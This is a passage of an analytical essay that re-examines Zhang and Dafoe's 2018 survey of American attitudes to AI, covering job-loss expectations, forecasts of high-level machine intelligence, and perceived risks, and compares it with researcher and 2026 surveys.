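The last experiment used the statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate. One group saw it with no time frame, and three others each saw it with "in 10 years", "in 20 years" or "in 50 years" at the end.

| Time horizon | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 years | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 20 years | 22% | 52% | 26% |
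| 50 years | 22% | 54% | 24% |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.219). Zhang and Dafoe found this puzzling, since anyone who expects machines to take over more work over time should be more pessimistic about jobs in 50 years than in 10. They suggest that people may expect a disruptive decade before institutions adapt. A simpler explanation is that respondents paid little attention to the time horizon. Each person saw only one, with no other to compare it with, and may have answered from a general feeling about machines and jobs. Asking the same people about all three horizons would help to tell these explanations apart.

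Zhang and Dafoe also wanted to extend an old series. Between 1983 and 2003 the US National Science Foundation ran eight surveys with a similar statement about "computers and factory automation". Compared with 2003, agreement in 2018 was 12 points lower and "don't know" was 18 points higher. Three changes in method get in the way of reading this as a change of opinion:

- **The technology.** "Automation and AI" could affect many more kinds of work than computers and factory automation, which may have left people less sure.
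- **The interview.** The older surveys were by telephone and the 2018 survey was online. Some studies find that people answer "don't know" more often online, although others find no difference.
- **The horizon.** The older surveys gave none, whereas the 2018 figures in the comparison come from the groups with horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years.

The third problem is fixable, because the 2018 group given no time horizon answered a question closer to the original. The reported changes imply that about 34% agreed in 2003 and 7% did not know, so roughly 36% of people with an opinion agreed, compared with 35% in that 2018 group. On this estimate, Americans with an opinion were about as pessimistic in 2018 as they had been 15 years earlier, and the main change was in how many gave no opinion. Pessimism has not grown steadily in Europe either. Euronews (2025) reports that 66% of people in the EU feared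 that AI and robots would cause job losses, down from 72% five years before.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) describes a later, more forceful version of the horizon experiment. Anil Menon, a political scientist there, and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from as early as 2026 to as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read the shorter forecasts were slightly more anxious about their jobs. But the forecasts did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining. The null result of 2018 was therefore probably not due only to respondents overlooking three words at the end of a sentence.

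Zhang had already found in three experiments that warnings about automation did little to change people's politics. Many Americans blame immigration and trade for lost jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on both even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) quotes Zhang's conclusion that greater awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. The paper, "No Rage Against the Machines", appeared in 2022 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to Zhang's list of publications.

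An experiment can show no average effect even when it changes people's views, because opposite changes cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information reduced concern overall, but it raised demand for policy among some people and lowered it among others, depending on their prior beliefs. Direct experience may also work differently from information. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had British adults use generative AI. The participants felt no more at risk and grew more positive about the technology, yet their support for progressive social policy rose. AI may therefore affect politics through something other than people's fear of losing their own jobs.

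## Forecasts and expectations of high-level machine intelligence

Zhang and Dafoe ended their 2018 survey with questions about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". They gave asking the common-sense questions that travel agents ask as an example of such a task, and told respondents to ignore work that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service. Respondents then estimated the chance that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years.

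The published medians are 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The 54% figure is one of the headline findings of the 2019 report, but it depends on how missing answers were recoded.

### How the median came to be 54%

The table puts the 10-year answers in order and, like the original analysis, counts missing answers as the mean of the others.

| Chance by 2028 | Share of respondents | Running total |
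|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5–20% | 8.2% | 12.7% |
| 20–40% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| 40–60% | 20.3% | 47.8% |
| *Don't know or skipped, counted as 54.1%* | 13.0% | 60.8% |
| 60–80% | 21.1% | 81.9% |
| 80–95% | 10.7% | 92.6% |
| More than 95% | 7.4% | 100% |

The mean forecast is 54.1%, calculated by multiplying each band's midpoint by its share of respondents, adding the results and dividing by the 87% who answered. Counting up from the lowest answer, the first four bands contain 47.8% of respondents and the next 13% are people who gave no answer, so the "median respondent" who predicts a 54% chance is in that group.

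Americans who made a forecast were divided, but leaned towards expecting high-level machine intelligence within ten years. The median answer was a 40–60% chance. About 45% of them put the chance above 60%, 32% put it below 40%, and 23% chose the middle band.

Missing answers do not distort the other two medians. For 2038, the middle respondent again gave no answer, but the filled-in value of 70.4% happens to be close to the midpoint of the 60–80% band, which is also the median among people who answered. For 2068, the median is the 80–95% band with or without the missing answers.

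The recoding also makes it harder to compare respondents without a computer science or engineering degree to those with one. Their published 10-year medians are 54% and 50%, respectively. The means are more informative, at 55% and 48% for 2028, and the gap widens to 81% and 69% for 2068.

### The public and AI researchers

The public expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than AI researchers did, however one handles the missing answers. Zhang and Dafoe mainly compared their results with those of a 2016 survey they had helped to run. In that survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) collected answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers, showing the chance of high-level machine intelligence rising over time from zero towards 100%. The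 average of these curves reached 50% in 2061. Using the same method, but without survey weights, Zhang and Dafoe got 2026 for the public.

The 2026 date is less precise than it looks because respondents were not asked about 2026. The fitted curves start from zero in 2018, and the average answer for 2028 was 54%, so the averaged curve was likely to pass 50% shortly before 2028.

The gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts also appears when no curves are fitted to the researchers' answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the unprocessed answers from a 2023 repeat of the researcher survey. The median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The American public had given much higher probabilities in 2018.

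The researchers were forecasting a more demanding milestone than the public was. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that the different definitions do not explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but neither of their two reasons is convincing.

A change of wording can move researchers' forecasts by more than the 35 years between the public's forecast of 2026 and the researchers' forecast of 2061, so the size of the gap does not rule out wording as a cause. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 122 years away instead of 45.

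In a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, respondents gave median probabilities for high-level machine intelligence of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. The 2019 report says the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording it prints describes computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being". The public therefore gave early dates under two fairly easy definitions, but the pilot can't show what people would have said about the hard one.

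Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence in *Forecasting AI Progress* by asking researchers about an easier target. They used forecasts from 289 of the researchers they surveyed in 2019 and early 2020. The target was machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. The 2016 survey, reanalysed in the same way, gives 2058, so the easier definition did not bring the date forward.

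The 2018 definition still differs because it omits the words "paid to do them." The median human cannot perform surgery or write software, so the definition, read literally, requires a machine only to outperform untrained people at most skilled tasks. Few respondents are likely to have read it so closely, but the lower standard may explain some of the public's confidence.

Other surveys have had similar results. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to Zhang and Dafoe, the experts put the date for a 50% chance between 2040 and 2050. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert gave 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039.

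The answer scale may have exaggerated the gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts at ten years. Researchers typed in numbers, while the public chose from bands, and any tendency to choose the middle band would raise a low forecast towards 50%. At 50 years, the same tendency would lower the public's forecast, but it still averaged 80%, compared with just over 50% in the researchers' combined forecast from 2016.

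Another difference in method makes the gap look smaller. The public gave a probability for each of three fixed dates, but only about half of the researchers did so. The rest gave a date for each of three fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier forecasts. Zhang and colleagues describe the forecasts made this way as 57% shorter, although their coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale implies about 43%. The result would not be statistically significant after their correction for multiple comparisons, but the same pattern appears in the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Comparing the public only with researchers who were given fixed dates would therefore widen the gap.

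The researchers' forecasts are not necessarily right. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind's Agent57 did so in March 2020. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, their forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while their forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. But their forecasts were not consistently too late. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the listed milestones would be reached by January 2022, and two were, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

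### Forecasts and capabilities in 2026

Researchers' forecasts have since moved earlier. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task was 2047, and the date for every occupation was 2110. Adamczewski combines the two questions and uses medians instead of means, which gives 2073, so the date still depends heavily on how the answers are summarized.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, people with strong records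 in forecasting tournaments, gave a date of 2047. If the 20% chance of no agreement this century is included, the experts' date for a 50% chance is roughly estimated to move to the late 2050s.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, under a definition that includes robotics. In 2020, their median forecast was still 50 years away.

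| Group and year of forecast | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| US public, 2018 | Almost all tasks, better than the median human | 2026 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Researchers, 2019 | Over 90% of tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
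| Experts, 2026 | AGI in non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI in non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |

Experts now expect faster progress than the public does on at least some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is at level 8, the average forecast for AI by 2040 was 7.25 among the public and 8.06 among experts. These questions differ from the one asked in 2018, and the public panel consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research, so the reversal from 2018 does not prove that Americans changed their minds.

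Concrete questions may bring out more doubt than abstract ones. YouGov (2026) asked American adults how AI would compare with professionals in ten years. Each person rated 15 of 22 kinds of work. A majority expected AI to match or beat professionals at only five of the 22: translating languages, creating software, predicting the weather, recommending content and predicting the stock market. Only 14% expected it to be better at running a business, and 13% at judging court cases. People also expected surprisingly little progress. For example, 34% said AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% said it would be in ten years. If respondents in 2018 had rated a list like this, they might have given a much lower chance that machines would soon do "almost all tasks".

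As of December 2026, AI meets much of the 2018 definition, but not all of it. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do three-hour tasks with 80% success, and the best systems now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The median human cannot program, so AI met the definition for software work some time ago. It has also met it for much other work done at a computer.

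High-level machine intelligence as Zhang and Dafoe defined it does not yet exist. Their 2018 definition excludes only tasks reserved for humans by law or culture, so it includes physical work such as cleaning, cooking, building and nursing, and robots still do most of these worse than an ordinary person. Someone who counted only desk work could reasonably argue that it already exists. The ten-year forecast has until 2028 to come true, and even then a single outcome can't show whether a forecast near 50% was a good one.

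### Support and expected consequences

Respondents were less supportive of developing high-level machine intelligence than of developing AI in general. In 2018, 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% neither supported nor opposed it, and 12% did not know. On the five-point scale, the mean response was almost exactly neutral, 0.24 points lower than for AI in general.

Support was again higher among men than women (39% against 25%), among people earning over $100,000 than those earning under $30,000 (47% against 24%), and among people with computer science or programming experience than those without (45% against 23%). A college degree predicted support for AI in general, but it did not predict support here once the regression controlled for other traits. When the regression also controlled for support for AI in general, people aged 73 or older were more favourable than those under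 38. Zhang and Dafoe add that graduates were significantly less favourable in this analysis, though their table does not mark that result as significant. They also note that the gender gap is at odds with some commentators' claim that fear of advanced AI is mainly a male concern.

Respondents then considered the long-run impact on humanity if such machines were developed. More expected harm (34%) than benefit (27%), and 18% did not know. The table shows their answers alongside those of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues.

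| Long-run impact | Public, 2018: share choosing it | Researchers, 2019: median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% | 20% |
| On balance good | 21% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 22% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 12% | 2% |

Each member of the public picked one outcome, whereas each researcher divided 100% among all five. The public's 12% for "extremely bad" is therefore a share of people, while the researchers' 2% is a probability, so the figures don't show that the public thought catastrophe six times as likely. If every American had held the median researcher's views and picked the likeliest outcome, all of them would have chosen "on balance good". The public's figure for "extremely bad" would then have been 0%, even though everyone saw a 2% chance of it.

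The 12% of Americans who chose "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction" did not necessarily expect extinction, since that answer also suits someone who expects mass poverty or a permanent dictatorship. The figure leaves out people who thought extinction was possible but a better outcome was more likely. Measuring how many people expect extinction, or think it possible, would take a separate question.

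Even so, researchers were a good deal more optimistic than the public, and the gap was larger than the 2019 report indicates. Zhang and Dafoe scored the outcomes from −2 to 2 and report an average of −0.17 for the public and 0.08 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. The researchers' score looks like a mistake, because Zhang and colleagues later gave 0.52 for the same survey. The higher figure fits the average probabilities in the 2019 report, which were 27% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad".

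Experts remain more hopeful than the public in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. When YouGov asked Americans about AI's effects on society, without specifying a time frame, 31% expected positive effects and 46% negative ones. Neither question mentions extinction or machines that outperform people at most work, so the answers can't be used to update the 2018 result. The difference between 42% and 31% also shows how much such figures can vary with the wording and the panel.

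### AI among 15 global risks

At the start of the survey, before reading anything about high-level machine intelligence, respondents rated AI as one of the lesser of 15 global risks. On average, they put the chance of harmful consequences from AI within ten years at 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15. Natural disasters were highest, at 69%. Respondents rated AI's expected impact at 2.29 on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic), above only the failure to address climate change. Excluding those who said they did not know lowers AI's figures slightly, to 44% and 2.23.

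Zhang and Dafoe see a possible gap between the public and experts here, and an opportunity to educate the public. But one of the two expert sources they cite is a World Economic Forum survey whose respondents also rated the harmful effects of new technologies as less likely and less damaging than other risks. That survey grouped AI with synthetic biology and geoengineering in a single item, so it provides little evidence about AI alone.

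They also suggest that people worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come after the ten-year period. That would reconcile the low ranking with the pessimism about long-run impact, since many respondents did not expect the technology to exist within ten years.

Zhang and Dafoe also draw a much weaker inference. They reason that if catastrophic harm from AI can come only from high-level machine intelligence, respondents' answers imply an 80% risk of such harm, given that the technology arrives within ten years. They appear to have divided the 45% chance of harm by the 54% chance of arrival, which gives 83%.

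The assumption is hard to accept. The survey described the risk as intended or unintended consequences of AI that cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, and ordinary AI could do that through cyber attacks or lost jobs. Without the assumption, we can infer almost nothing about the conditional risk from the two averages. For a person who answers 45% for harm and 54% for high-level machine intelligence, the conditional risk could be anywhere from zero, if all of the harm falls within the 46% chance that the technology does not arrive, to 83%, if all of it comes in futures where the technology does arrive.

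Dividing one average by another also hides what individuals believed. Anyone who rated harm as more likely than high-level machine intelligence must have expected some of the harm to come from simpler AI, but the published averages don't show how many people did so. Respondents' tendency to choose the middle option distorts the ratio further, because two answers near 50% always produce a ratio near 100%. A respondent who chose 40–60% both times out of uncertainty would count as certain that high-level machine intelligence will cause a global disaster.
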